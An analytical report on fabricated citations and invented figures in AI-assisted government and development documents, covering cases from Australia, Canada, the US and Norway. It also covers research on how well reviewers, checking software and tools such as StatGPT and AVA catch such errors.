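Deloitte's cases involved work that governments had paid for. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm, for about A$440,000, to review the rules and computer system it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the review in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book that did not exist. He then found about 20 errors, including a made-up quotation from a court judgment about welfare debts.

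A revised version appeared in October. It had 127 references instead of 141, left out the quotation and disclosed that the work had involved GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, but did not say that AI had caused the errors. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations were unchanged.

The Canadian case is closer to a development framework because the document was a plan. The government of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a health workforce plan, which the province released in May 2025. In November the Independent, a local news outlet, reported that at least four of the plan's references were to papers that did not exist. Some were attributed to real researchers, and the plan cited invented papers to support claims about cost-effectiveness. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI to support a small number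 of research citations, but not to write the plan. It stood by the recommendations and said it would correct the references.

According to Deloitte, people wrote the plan and used AI only to help with the sources. The same had happened in Tromsø. A rule that covers only AI-written text would not apply to this use, which drafters may consider harmless because it does not change the argument.

### Cases in the United States and the European Union

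In May 2025 the White House released the "Make Our Children Healthy Again" report, led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not exist. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* reports that the Washington Post then found references that appeared to be AI-generated. Some of the web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations, which is stronger evidence of AI use than a nonexistent study. A White House spokesperson blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the report with a corrected version.

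The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also published reports with faulty references. German researchers found links in them that did not work, and the agency said it had used AI for minor editing. If that is correct, asking a model to lightly edit a finished text may be enough to damage its references.

A further case from Kennedy's department came in June 2026, when it issued two notices with new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress had set aside $101 million for the programme that year. The notices required grant holders to teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works, and cited seven articles on the subject. Two local governments and two non-profit organisations sued, and one of their lawyers could not find five of the articles as cited. Two seemed to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles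 in different journals.

The similar articles gave the department little support. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), the department had cited one for a claim about adolescents' decisions, but the article concerned sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. The notices contained both fabricated sources and misattributed findings.

Judge Christopher Cooper of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on the policy on 19 August in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). He wrote that the studies appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The phrase describes a pattern and is not a finding that anyone in the department used AI. Cooper was also working from an early record that the government had barely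 contested.

The court blocked the new conditions while the case continues but did not restore the grants the department had already cancelled. The citations took up only a small part of the ruling. Cooper also thought that key terms were too vague to follow, that the department had ignored evidence against abstinence-only teaching, and that it had not explained why it was changing course, so the conditions would probably have failed even with genuine references. In October, Hennepin County alleged that the government had illegally awarded the money to a contractor with links to President Trump (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*).

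### Whether the fabrications changed decisions

PwC concluded that the invented sources had no effect on Tromsø's proposal. They appeared in a passage on how school size relates to quality, and the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. The timing also supports this conclusion. The passage was written before anyone asked ChatGPT for sources, so they cannot have persuaded its author.

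PwC's evidence is enough to show that the fabrications did not create the policy of larger schools, but it is much weaker on individual closures. The 2021 decision set a direction but did not choose which schools to close. It also gave weight to the quality of education and required a systematic analysis before any change. PwC found it unclear what had determined the proposed structure, or how the criteria in the proposal related to the council's principles. If the reasons for choosing particular schools are unknown, it is hard to rule out that the research passage influenced some of those choices.

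Even if PwC is completely right, adding evidence after a decision misleads the public about what the decision was based on. A preference for larger schools is a political choice, and residents can oppose it as one. When the proposal cites seven studies, that preference looks like a research finding, and a parent who disagrees appears to be disagreeing with experts. The council had not yet voted, and the consultation was meant to let residents influence the proposal, but they prepared their comments and attended meetings with a false picture of the evidence.

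PwC partly accepts this, saying that the invented references could damage trust in the municipality. Its findings also show that a document can give a false picture without AI. The evidence document described a scoring matrix that rated each school and kindergarten on factors such as capacity, finances and environmental impact. The group spent a lot of time on the matrix but did not use it for the final proposal, partly because many of the factors were hard to quantify. Because the description stayed in the document, readers could reasonably have believed that the matrix had determined which schools to close, and even a perfect check of the references would not have corrected them.

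Deloitte and the Australian department defended the welfare review much as PwC assessed Tromsø's proposal, by separating the references from the recommendations. Rudge rejected this defence. The revised review often replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to Rudge that the original claim had not rested on any particular evidence. The first version misrepresented the basis for the claim even if the claim was common knowledge in the field and the new references prove it. The invented quotation is harder to defend, because it misstated the law to a government that was asking whether its system complied with it.

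American administrative law is stricter about reasons given after a decision. In the teenage pregnancy case, government lawyers told the court that grant holders would have more freedom than the notices implied. Cooper refused to take this into account because a court may consider only the reasons the agency itself gave at the time. An agency therefore cannot easily defend a policy that cites false sources by finding better ones later. It must normally make the decision again with a proper explanation.

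Crosscheck argues that the false citations in that case served a purpose, because they appeared where the law demanded evidence. Congress had reserved three-quarters of the grant money for repeating programmes that rigorous studies had shown to be effective. The department also required body literacy in those programmes, while admitting that the country had almost no teaching standards for it. The argument is persuasive about what the citations were for, but it does not establish that anyone invented them deliberately. A drafter who asks a model for studies on a subject with hardly any research is likely to get false ones, even without intending to deceive.

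The claim that fabrications did no harm is therefore most convincing when a document records a choice already made for other, publicly known reasons, and least convincing when the document is meant to supply the evidence, as with a cost-effectiveness estimate in a workforce plan. In either case, discovery of the fabrications is itself disruptive. Tromsø had to abandon its consultation after more than a year of work, and South Africa's policy was delayed by about a year.

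This defence would be harder to make for an invented baseline than for an invented reference, because a false baseline distorts every progress report that uses it, while a false reference does its damage mainly when people read the document. Suppose a ministry has already decided to raise treatment coverage to 60 per cent, and a model fills the empty baseline cell with 41 per cent when the true figure is 55. The invented figure did not change the decision, but if coverage later reaches 58 per cent, the ministry will report a gain of 17 percentage points when the real gain was 3.

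### How much the cases reveal

These cases do not show how common fabricated content is in government documents, because they came to light only when somebody looked. The finders and the time they took are known for five of the documents:

| Document | Who found the false material | Time after publication |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | A news outlet | 2 weeks |
| US notices on teenage pregnancy | A lawyer challenging the policy | About 3 weeks |
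| Tromsø's evidence document | University staff writing a response | Just over 5 weeks |
| Deloitte's review for Australia | A legal academic | Within 2 months |
| Deloitte's plan for Newfoundland and Labrador | A news outlet | About 6 months |

None of the people who found the fabrications worked for the body that published the document. Most had a professional or legal reason to read it closely, and several of the documents were already controversial. A district health plan seldom has such readers. The five known cases would imply ten in total if outsiders expose half of all affected documents, or 100 if they expose one in 20. The cases do not show which figure is closer.

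The Next Web cites a study in *Nature* in which 2.6 per cent of academic papers published in 2025 contained at least one citation that may have been hallucinated, up from 0.3 per cent in 2024. The study counted affected papers within a defined set, but the government cases do not come from such a set, so they do not give a rate. The academic rate may not apply to government documents, since ministries and journals have different authors, deadlines and review procedures.

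The cases provide even less evidence about invented targets, indicators and baselines. The people who exposed them mostly began by looking up references, so a document with genuine references and invented figures could have passed the same check. A false reference also often names a living author who can deny writing the work, or a journal whose editor can confirm that it never appeared there. A made-up baseline attributed to "ministry data, 2024" names no author or journal, so only someone with access to the ministry's records could show that it was false, and that person would first need a reason to doubt a plausible number.

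## Why reviewers and checking software miss fabricated content

While Tromsø's evidence document was still a draft, a commenter asked whether AI had generated its sources, and nobody followed up. Most invented content does not prompt even that question. Reviewers judge a document partly by how polished it looks, because consistent codes, standard wording and sensible numbers used to require some knowledge of the subject. A language model produces them whether or not the content is real.

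Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, examine an AI-generated reference to a 2022 article on single-session treatments for mental health problems. The first author has published on that subject, and the two co-authors have published with the first author. The journal exists, the volume number fits the year, and the page numbers fit the volume. The DOI does not resolve, but it begins the same way as the journal's real ones. A reader who knows the field well might find the reference more convincing than someone new to it would, because they would recognise the names as collaborators.

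Peer reviewers miss such references too. Bienz and colleagues checked the papers that four computing conferences published in 2021 and 2025. They found no untraceable references in the 2021 papers, but 38 in the 2025 papers, spread over 13 of the 353 papers they examined. All 13 had passed peer review. Bienz and colleagues argue that reviewers cannot reliably spot these references by reading them and do not have time to look up every one.

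### How often professionals catch errors

Recent experiments have measured how well professionals check AI-written drafts, though none described here planted an invented goal, target or indicator. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper, managers in finance and human resources had 20 minutes to review up to five budgets or job descriptions with planted errors. The researchers told some managers that the drafts came from an AI tool, and others that they came from an "AI employee" or a human employee. The analysis covered 813 managers.

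Managers who believed the drafts came from an AI tool found 41 per cent of the errors on average. About 30 per cent of the problems they flagged were not among the planted errors. Who managers thought had written the drafts made no significant difference across the whole sample, so there is no sign that they checked AI text more carefully. In companies that list AI agents on their organisation charts, managers found 37 per cent of the errors in work labelled as an "AI tool's" and about 7 percentage points fewer in work labelled as an "AI employee's".

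Some of the errors were visible in the documents themselves. The State of Brand gives the example of a budget with a claim that a contract would reduce costs, while the attached spreadsheet showed expenses rising. Made-up indicators may not contradict anything else in a draft, so reviewers would probably catch fewer of them.

Almost all the managers asked for a second reviewer when it was free. Two reviewers who each found 41 per cent of the errors independently would together find 65 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because an error that looks plausible to one reviewer is likely to look plausible to the other.

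Doctors also missed many errors in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct the errors adequately. All but one physician sent at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75 per cent of the participants considered the drafts safe.

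*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a more encouraging result. An audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. One item is very little evidence, but the result makes sense because a physician can check a procedure against the patient's record. A framework reviewer can make a similar check only with the official list to hand.

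A suggested answer can also change a reviewer's own judgement. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. A baseline already typed into a table may influence a reviewer in the same way. The review found no studies that directly tested whether fluent language makes people trust AI more, so that part of the explanation is plausible but unproven.

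Telling reviewers exactly what to look for seems to help. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists to judge a model's answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. The scientists readily noticed wrong and incomplete answers. When they worked through a list of 20 error patterns, they found subtle hallucinations and citation errors they had overlooked. In an experiment at Boston University described by Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warning made students significantly more likely to check the summaries, but had no significant effect on how often they checked the mathematics. Some students blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline.

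Checking takes longer when a draft does not show where its facts came from. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 researchers use language models to look for information and found that unclear sourcing was one of the main obstacles. A results table creates the same obstacle in every row where the source is given only as "national statistics".

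### A checker that misread the references

Software can look up every reference in a long document, but its errors can make real references look fabricated. In January 2026 the information systems researcher H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. A reader asked how this figure fitted with the paper's breakdown of errors, and İlter re-examined the data. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), published in November, found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14 per cent.

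The first version extracted the references from PDF files, a process that often loses the spaces between words. The program then searched the text for DOIs, using a pattern that accepted any unbroken run of letters, digits, dots, colons and slashes. When the space after a DOI was missing, the pattern also matched the text that followed. In one case, the program read the valid DOI 10.1145/3544548.3581340, the letters "URL" and the web address after them as a single identifier. No such identifier exists, so the lookup failed and the program recorded the reference as a hallucination.

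Lost spaces also stopped real titles from matching their database records, and the program mistook pieces of tables and captions for references. İlter traced all 939 citations that the first version had called phantoms:

| What the "phantom" turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| A real work that the new check confirmed automatically | 652 |
| A real work with a wrong identifier, a web page or similar source, or an item not checked | 42 |
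| A reference that İlter reviewed by hand and did not find to be fabricated | 37 |
| Text with no matching reference in the paper, probably a fragment of a table or caption | 208 |

None of the 939 references the program flagged was fabricated. It missed all 13 real fabrications, nine of which were in the 16 papers, out of 50, from which it had extracted no references at all.

For the new version, İlter read the references from the papers' source files, kept "not found" separate from "not checked", and reviewed 326 doubtful cases. İlter prepared the verdicts with help from Claude, and no second person checked them. Four references remained unresolved, but even if all four were fabricated, the rate would be only 0.19 per cent. The result covers survey papers in one field and does not measure how often ministries publish false references.

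Development frameworks would be harder to extract than reference lists because most of their content is in tables. If a page break separates a code from its indicator, or a merged cell joins two indicators, a program may report an item that isn't in the document.

Reading the references correctly did not make the fabrications easy to find. Nine of the 13 mixed real and false parts. One gave the correct identifier of a well-known paper on a method called Self-Refine, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Someone who followed the identifier would have found a real paper on the right subject. A program that compared the authors' names flagged only two of these nine, partly because some of the altered titles no longer led to the real work.

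### False alarms when fabrications are rare

The usefulness of a checker depends heavily on how common fabrications are. Suppose a checker catches 90 per cent of fabricated references and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real ones. If p is the share of references that are fabricated, then

share of flags that are right = 0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))

For a batch of 1,000 references, the expected results are:

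| Share fabricated | Fabricated | Caught | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 49.9 | 2.5% |
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 20% | 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

At İlter's rate of 0.14 per cent, only about one flag in 40 is right, and an editor who keeps looking up flagged references that turn out to be real might well start to ignore the checker. When 20 per cent of the references are fabricated, about four flags in five are right, but the checker misses 20 fabrications. Its flags are right more often than wrong only if more than about 5 per cent of the references are fabricated.

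Fewer false alarms would help, but the rate has to be extremely low. İlter's improved program flagged 49 references as possible fabrications before the manual review. Only five were fabricated, even though the program wrongly flagged just about 0.5 per cent of the genuine references. It classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works.

Publishers and journalists therefore use such tools to choose what people should check. For the article by Naddaf and Quill, the company Grounded AI ran its checker on more than 4,000 academic publications from 2025, and *Nature*'s news team checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. The team confirmed that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. Another 22 were false alarms, often because the tool did not recognise a journal's reference format. The team could not settle the remaining 13,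 some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English, as frameworks from many low- and middle-income countries do.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates the overall rate of hallucinated references without judging individual ones. It measures the share of references that matched no record before language models were in use, treats that share as the normal level of typing and matching errors, and attributes the later increase to hallucination. If 3 per cent failed to match before and 4 per cent fail now, for example, hallucinations account for about 1 per cent of all references. This is a sensible way to estimate the size of the problem, but an editor cannot use it to identify which references to remove.

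### Language models as checkers

Unlike a lookup program, a language model can read a whole document and compare it with its sources. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, tested how well this works by planting errors in academic papers, including typing errors, sentences with their meaning reversed and absurd insertions. They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find 180 of these errors in 60 documents. It found 50 per cent when given one document at a time, 60 per cent in small batches (a difference too small to mean much with this sample) and 2.8 per cent in large batches. It most often missed the plausible errors, which are also the most likely to occur in practice.

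*Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) reports a test that is closer to checking a results table. The researchers introduced deliberate errors into a table of information from ten sources, then asked a model to check it against those sources. The model accepted nine of the ten wrong publication dates. It also missed swapped rows and columns, which had put wrong information into 40 cells, and it cited page numbers as evidence that those cells were right. In a results framework, swapping two rows would give each indicator the other's baseline. The page numbers would make this worse because they look like proof that a check took place.

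Giving a model an official record can weaken its checking if the record has gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, November 2026) tested whether models notice that a cited document is out of date. It used 48 cases in which one internet technical standard had replaced another. Each model saw an answer that cited the old standard for a date after the replacement, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. The abstracts did not include any sentence that mentioned the replacement. In some runs, the model also received a line from an amendment record, which lists replaced documents.

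With a correct record, each of the four models caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 citations to these standards each model caught.

| Model | Texts alone | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
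|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every model did worse with the incomplete record than with the texts alone, and most of the missed citations passed without comment. The drop was nearly as large when the record contained the true statement "no replacement recorded". With a warning, three of the models made up most of the drop, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5, for instance, wrongly objected to 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, the same number as with the texts alone. It made no such mistakes with the unqualified record.

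Shah and colleagues point out that trusting the record was reasonable, since nothing in the task suggested it was incomplete. They got similar results after deleting a different random half of the replacements, but the two rounds together covered only 36 cases from one collection. In most of the 48 cases, the old and new standards had nearly identical titles, which made the replacement easier to notice. Where the titles differed, the models caught fewer replacements, even without a record.

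This test covered superseded documents, not invented ones. It is relevant to SDG indicators because their wording can change every year. If a ministry gave a checking tool a list of revisions that stopped at 2025, the tool might approve the old wording of indicator 3.8.2 even if it was also given the new wording. In a check for invented items, a gap in the list would cause the opposite mistake, because a real indicator missing from the list would look fabricated.

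### Agreement, repetition and surface clues

Naser looked for filters that are quicker than searching a database for every reference. One is to check whether several models cite the same title. Of the titles that only one of the ten models cited, 16.5 per cent matched a database record. The share rose to 87.4 per cent for titles that two models cited and 95.6 per cent for three or more. In the paper's more detailed breakdown, the share was 91.8 per cent for exactly three models and 97 per cent for five or more.

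Repeating a prompt to a single model works on the same principle. When a model received the same prompt three times, 28.6 per cent of the references it gave only once matched a record, compared with 88.9 per cent of those it gave at least twice. According to Naser, a model reproduces a real reference from what it has learned, while an invented one is partly random and comes out differently each time.

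Naser also trained a classifier on 27 features of a reference's text, such as the number of authors and the length of the title. It sorted 79.1 per cent of references correctly, compared with 58.3 per cent for calling every reference real. Given a random pair of one real and one hallucinated reference, it rated the hallucinated one as more suspicious 88 per cent of the time. This fell to an average of 83 per cent for references from models not in its training data, and to 67 per cent for the hardest model, Kimi K2.5. Its main clue was that hallucinated references named fewer authors. Only 5 per cent of them used "et al.", compared with 22 per cent of real ones. A newer model that listed authors more fully would weaken that clue.

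These figures probably differ from the share of references that exist, because Naser's strict scoring counted many real papers with garbled details as hallucinated. If the agreement and repetition figures include the prompts that gave every model the same list of real papers, that list explains part of the success of agreement and repetition. Models from the same developer also tend to cite the same titles, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models. Of all the different titles cited by GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, 54 per cent were cited by both, compared with 15 to 25 per cent for most pairs.

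### Whether agreement would work for indicators

Agreement between models is useful for checking references because two models that each make up an article on maternal health are very unlikely to produce the same title, authors, journal and year. It is less useful for indicators, which have far fewer parts that can vary. After 3.1.2 the obvious next code is 3.1.3, and if a model adds a third indicator on maternal health, its subject is likely to be one of a few, such as care after birth or reviews of maternal deaths.

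Target levels vary even less, because planners like round numbers. Suppose three models each invent a coverage level for 2030, and each is equally likely to choose 80, 90 or 100 per cent. At least two will agree 78 per cent of the time, and all three will agree 11 per cent of the time, even though no official body has adopted any of these levels. A filter that accepted any level that at least two models gave would let most of these inventions through.

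Checking whether models agree also favours the text copied most often on the web. Models trained before March 2026 would probably all give the old definition of indicator 3.8.2, and a filter based on agreement would treat this as confirmation. A correct indicator from a district plan could fail the same test because only one model was trained on the plan.

The closest evidence on whether repeating a question works as a check on figures comes from UNICEF, and it is inconclusive. When a model gave a number in both rounds, the two numbers matched about half the time. More than half of these matching numbers must have been wrong if UNICEF's accuracy of 21.2 per cent covers only answers with a number, but nearly all of them could have been right if it covers all answers. Nobody appears to have tested agreement or repetition on indicators, and Naser's percentages should not be applied to them until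 someone does.

### Why invented indicators are harder to catch

Most automatic checks depend on identifiers and databases that cover academic articles well and other documents poorly. Government reports, survey reports and working papers are grey literature, meaning documents issued outside academic publishing, and they often have no DOI. İlter found that grey literature, web pages and software made up under 4 per cent of the references in the 50 survey papers, and left most of these out of the check. But in the World Bank's report on obesity in South Asia, 218 of the 366 references (60 per cent) were to reports, policy documents and news articles, which a tool that handled only academic works would have skipped.

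Indicators have no equivalent of the DOI system. This hardly matters for the SDGs, because a program can compare each code with the official list and find that 3.1.3 is not on it. Wording and numbers need more care. Many citation checkers accept a title that is roughly 85 per cent similar to the record, to allow for typing errors and missing subtitles. Changing the 70 in target 3.1 to 50 creates a different commitment but alters only one character out of about 90, so the false version would be almost 99 per cent similar to the real one and would pass the same test. A checker for targets would have to compare every number exactly.

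Many national and district frameworks have no searchable official list of indicators. The adopted version may be a scanned PDF, an annex to a council decision or a spreadsheet on one official's computer, and a committee may have amended it since. Failing to find a district indicator online is therefore very weak evidence that it was invented, and a careful tool would report it as "not checked".

Even if a search finds the indicator, it may still be invented. Bienz and colleagues warn that published false references can enter the records of services such as Google Scholar, where other authors find them and copy them in good faith. An invented indicator could spread the same way if one district borrowed it from a neighbour's plan. A reviewer who searched for it would find a government document with the same code and wording, and would have good reason to think it was real.

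## Drafting and research tools in use in development institutions

Reviewers and checking software can catch an invented figure only after it is in the draft. Some development institutions also have tools for use during drafting. Mongolia's government has an assistant that suggests indicators for officials to review. The IMF's StatGPT fetches figures from official databases, and the World Bank's AVA answers questions only from Bank reports. None of these institutions appears to have published a factual error rate for its tool, so the case for each tool depends mainly on its design.

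### Mongolia's planning assistant

Mongolia's Ministry of Economy and Development has added an assistant called AI Туслах ("AI Assistant") to the government's online planning platform. It was still in its pilot phase in April 2026, according to PAGE (2026), a United Nations partnership on green economic policy that supported the work. The ministry has high staff turnover and few specialists, and it wants the assistant to help planners, including new ones, write indicators for tracking each project. When a planner opens a project's entry, the assistant can suggest indicators along with units, baselines, target levels and possible data sources. The planner can change the suggestions before adding them to the plan.

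PAGE gives the example of Thermal Power Plant No. 5, a 300-megawatt power station. The assistant might suggest measuring its installed capacity, construction progress, annual electricity generation, budget spending and the number of jobs created. These are legitimate proposals, because a ministry can choose how to monitor its own project and the assistant does not attribute any of these measures to an official framework.

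Other parts of a suggestion state facts. The made-up entry below, for a project to repair a city's heating network, shows the difference.

| Field | Suggestion | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Heat lost in the network | Proposal |
| Unit | Per cent of heat produced | Part of the proposal |
| Target | 12% by 2030 | Proposal, unless the entry attributes it to an existing plan |
| Baseline | 18.4% in 2025 | Statement of fact |
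| Data source | The heating company's annual report | Statement that the report exists and contains the figure |

If nobody measured heat losses in 2025, the baseline is fabricated, even if the indicator is sensible. A target is also a statement of fact when it is attributed to an existing plan. Mongolia's national climate plan commits the country to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 30.3 per cent by 2030, so an entry that gave the plan's target as 35 per cent would be wrong, though a ministry could still propose 35 per cent as a new target.

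Baselines for a new power station are easy to set because most of them are zero. The station has no capacity and generates no electricity before it opens. Repairs to an existing network need measured baselines, and so do most health and education programmes. PAGE does not explain where the assistant gets its baselines or whether it leaves the field empty when it has none.

The platform also automatically flags duplicate entries, verifies agency names, and looks for inconsistencies in indicators and budgets. These checks address a real administrative problem, because in 2023 the ministry merged plans from 39 ministries and agencies into a spreadsheet with more than 34,000 rows, which staff spent weeks compiling and verifying by hand. But an invented baseline of 18.4 per cent would probably pass every check, because it duplicates nothing, the agency is real, and the figure is consistent with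 a target of 12 per cent. If the assistant supplied a baseline for each of 34,000 rows and 1 per cent were wrong, the plan would contain 340 false baselines.

That leaves the planner's review as the main protection, and it is likely to be weakest among the newcomers the assistant is meant to help. In the experiment with radiologists, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers far more than very experienced ones. PAGE reports no evaluation of the assistant's accuracy. The ministry could run one with fairly little effort by looking up a sample of accepted baselines in the sources named beside them.

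### How StatGPT answers a request

In the IMF's own test, ChatGPT gave correct growth figures at most 34 per cent of the time. In StatGPT, Tebrake and colleagues have the language model write a query instead of producing the figure itself. The query is a structured request that a database can run, and the database returns the published figure. StatGPT works with datasets in SDMX, a standard format that statistical agencies use to exchange data.

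The user guide for a website built on StatGPT, Global Trusted Data Commons' *GTDC Portal User Guide*, includes the request "Give me the data on Japan's government debt for 2023." The software's developer notes, StatGPT's *CLAUDE.md*, list the steps that such a request goes through:

1. The software puts the request into a standard form.
2. It identifies the country and period, here Japan and 2023.
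3. It searches for indicators that match "government debt", by meaning as well as by keyword.
4. It identifies the datasets that contain them.
5. It checks whether those datasets have data for the country and period.
6. It runs the query and formats the figures that come back.

In the guide's example, StatGPT finds two datasets and prompts the user to choose one. The first is the *World Economic Outlook*, which gives government debt as a percentage of GDP and in the national currency. The second is described as "detailed portfolio investment in government debt securities". StatGPT recommends the first for a general overview, but the user picks the second. StatGPT then prompts the user to specify the countries in which Japan holds these investments, and suggests the United States, Germany and China.

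The second dataset therefore covers Japanese investments in other governments' debt, not the Japanese government's own debt. A drafter who chose it because "detailed" sounded more precise would get exact official figures on the wrong subject. The follow-up question is a useful warning, because finding out how much Japan's government owes doesn't require naming a foreign country. But the guide presents the exchange only as an example of choosing between datasets.

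### What can still go wrong with an exact figure

According to Tebrake and colleagues, StatGPT gives users the exact published figures "every time". Tebrake says it doesn't hallucinate because the user controls the query and a database runs it. This is a good argument that StatGPT won't invent a number when it queries a database, but the query could still be for the wrong data.

Even a simple request can have many possible answers. For a request for G7 growth and inflation indicators, Tebrake's slides show 20 possible sources and 11 possible series, including two versions of the American consumer price index. In Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, Stefaan Verhulst and Adam Zable warn that poor metadata can lead even a well-designed system to the wrong series, unit or period. For instance, a system might treat "inflation" as whichever price index is easiest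 to find.

The request about Japan could go wrong in several of these ways even with the right dataset. The *World Economic Outlook* has both gross and net government debt, which can differ widely. Someone who copied a figure in yen into a column of percentages would notice the mistake, but they might miss a mix-up of gross and net debt, which look alike in a table. Countries can also be mixed up, since "Congo" could mean either of two neighbouring states that both have official statistics.

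The IMF revises its figures, so a reviewer who later looks up a correctly copied baseline may also find a different number. The portal shows when a dataset was last updated, links to the source and lets users view the processing steps. These details make it possible to trace a wrong choice, provided that the drafter keeps them with the number.

Besides querying databases, StatGPT can also search the web and answer questions from publications, using tools listed in its developer notes. The notes require data answers to cite their sources and use exact values. However, when the model repeats a figure from a web page, no database query controls what it writes, so the usual risks of retrieval apply.

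Evidence on how often StatGPT chooses the right series is hard to find. EPAM, the software company that built version 2.0 with the IMF, announced it in November 2024, after more than 100 representatives of statistical organisations had evaluated it on eight public datasets, according to BigDATAwire's *EPAM Unveils StatGPT 2.0 Platform with IMF, Enhancing Global Data Accessibility*. The trial was substantial, but the number of evaluators does not measure accuracy. Repeating the IMF's G7 test would not be enough, because its prompt named the publication, the countries and the years. A harder test would use vague requests such as "government debt in Congo" and count how often the system asked the right clarifying question before answering.

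A more basic limit for development frameworks is that StatGPT can query only data that an agency has published in a suitable form. It cannot retrieve a district's immunisation rate from a scanned report, for example. Tebrake and colleagues call on agencies to open their databases to such queries and improve their metadata. Drafters who have only an ordinary chatbot can start with a general question, narrow it to one dataset and then ask for the specific figures. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT The Dangers of Asking AI About Statistics* (2026) describes this as the IMF researchers' short-term solution. It should help with choosing the series, but without a database query, the chatbot may still copy the number incorrectly.

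### How AVA checks its answers

AVA, short for "AI + Verified Analysis", works with text as well as numbers. It answers questions from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports and declines when the reports do not support an answer. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and a field study of its use. Its authors include AVA's builders. Most worked at the World Bank and one at the software company Nouswise, and they acknowledge that their backgrounds shaped the design and the evaluation.

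Before anyone asks a question, software converts the reports from PDF into text and divides them into pieces as small as a paragraph or a table cell. It records each piece's place in the report, which allows AVA to cite the exact page.

When a question arrives, four software agents, all based on the small language model GPT-4o-mini, look for evidence. The first splits the question into smaller ones and the second decides how to search for each. The third moves through the reports' sections and cross-references to collect passages, and the fourth sorts and ranks them. A larger model then writes the answer and ties each claim to a passage. Finally, a separate model checks the answer sentence by sentence and calculates two scores. Coverage is the share of claims with direct support:

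coverage = claims that a retrieved passage directly supports ÷ all claims in the answer

The other score, agreement, measures how consistent the sources are with one another. If either score is too low, or the evidence is too thin, AVA declines to answer, explains why and suggests other questions. Karnatak and colleagues do not give a numerical threshold.

This design makes an invented source unlikely, because AVA links to reports already in its library. It is less certain to stop a false claim, because the checker is a small language model (GPT-4o-mini with extra training), and models in other tests often approved plausible errors. High agreement can also be misleading, since several Bank reports may repeat a figure from the same survey.

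AVA also inherits any errors in its library. If the library contained a report with false references, such as the World Bank report on obesity in South Asia, AVA could repeat an unsupported claim from that report with a correct page number, and the checker would count the claim as supported.

### Refusals and measured performance

With about 50 reports in its library, AVA declined 40 to 70 per cent of questions. After the team expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports on 9 July 2025, the refusal rate fell below 10 per cent and stayed there until the end of the study. The larger library is the most likely reason, because the team did not change the threshold for evidence.

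A low refusal rate is not necessarily good, because the rate would also fall if the checker accepted loosely related passages, which are easier to find in a larger library. Someone would have to compare a sample of answers with the cited pages to rule this out, and Karnatak and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

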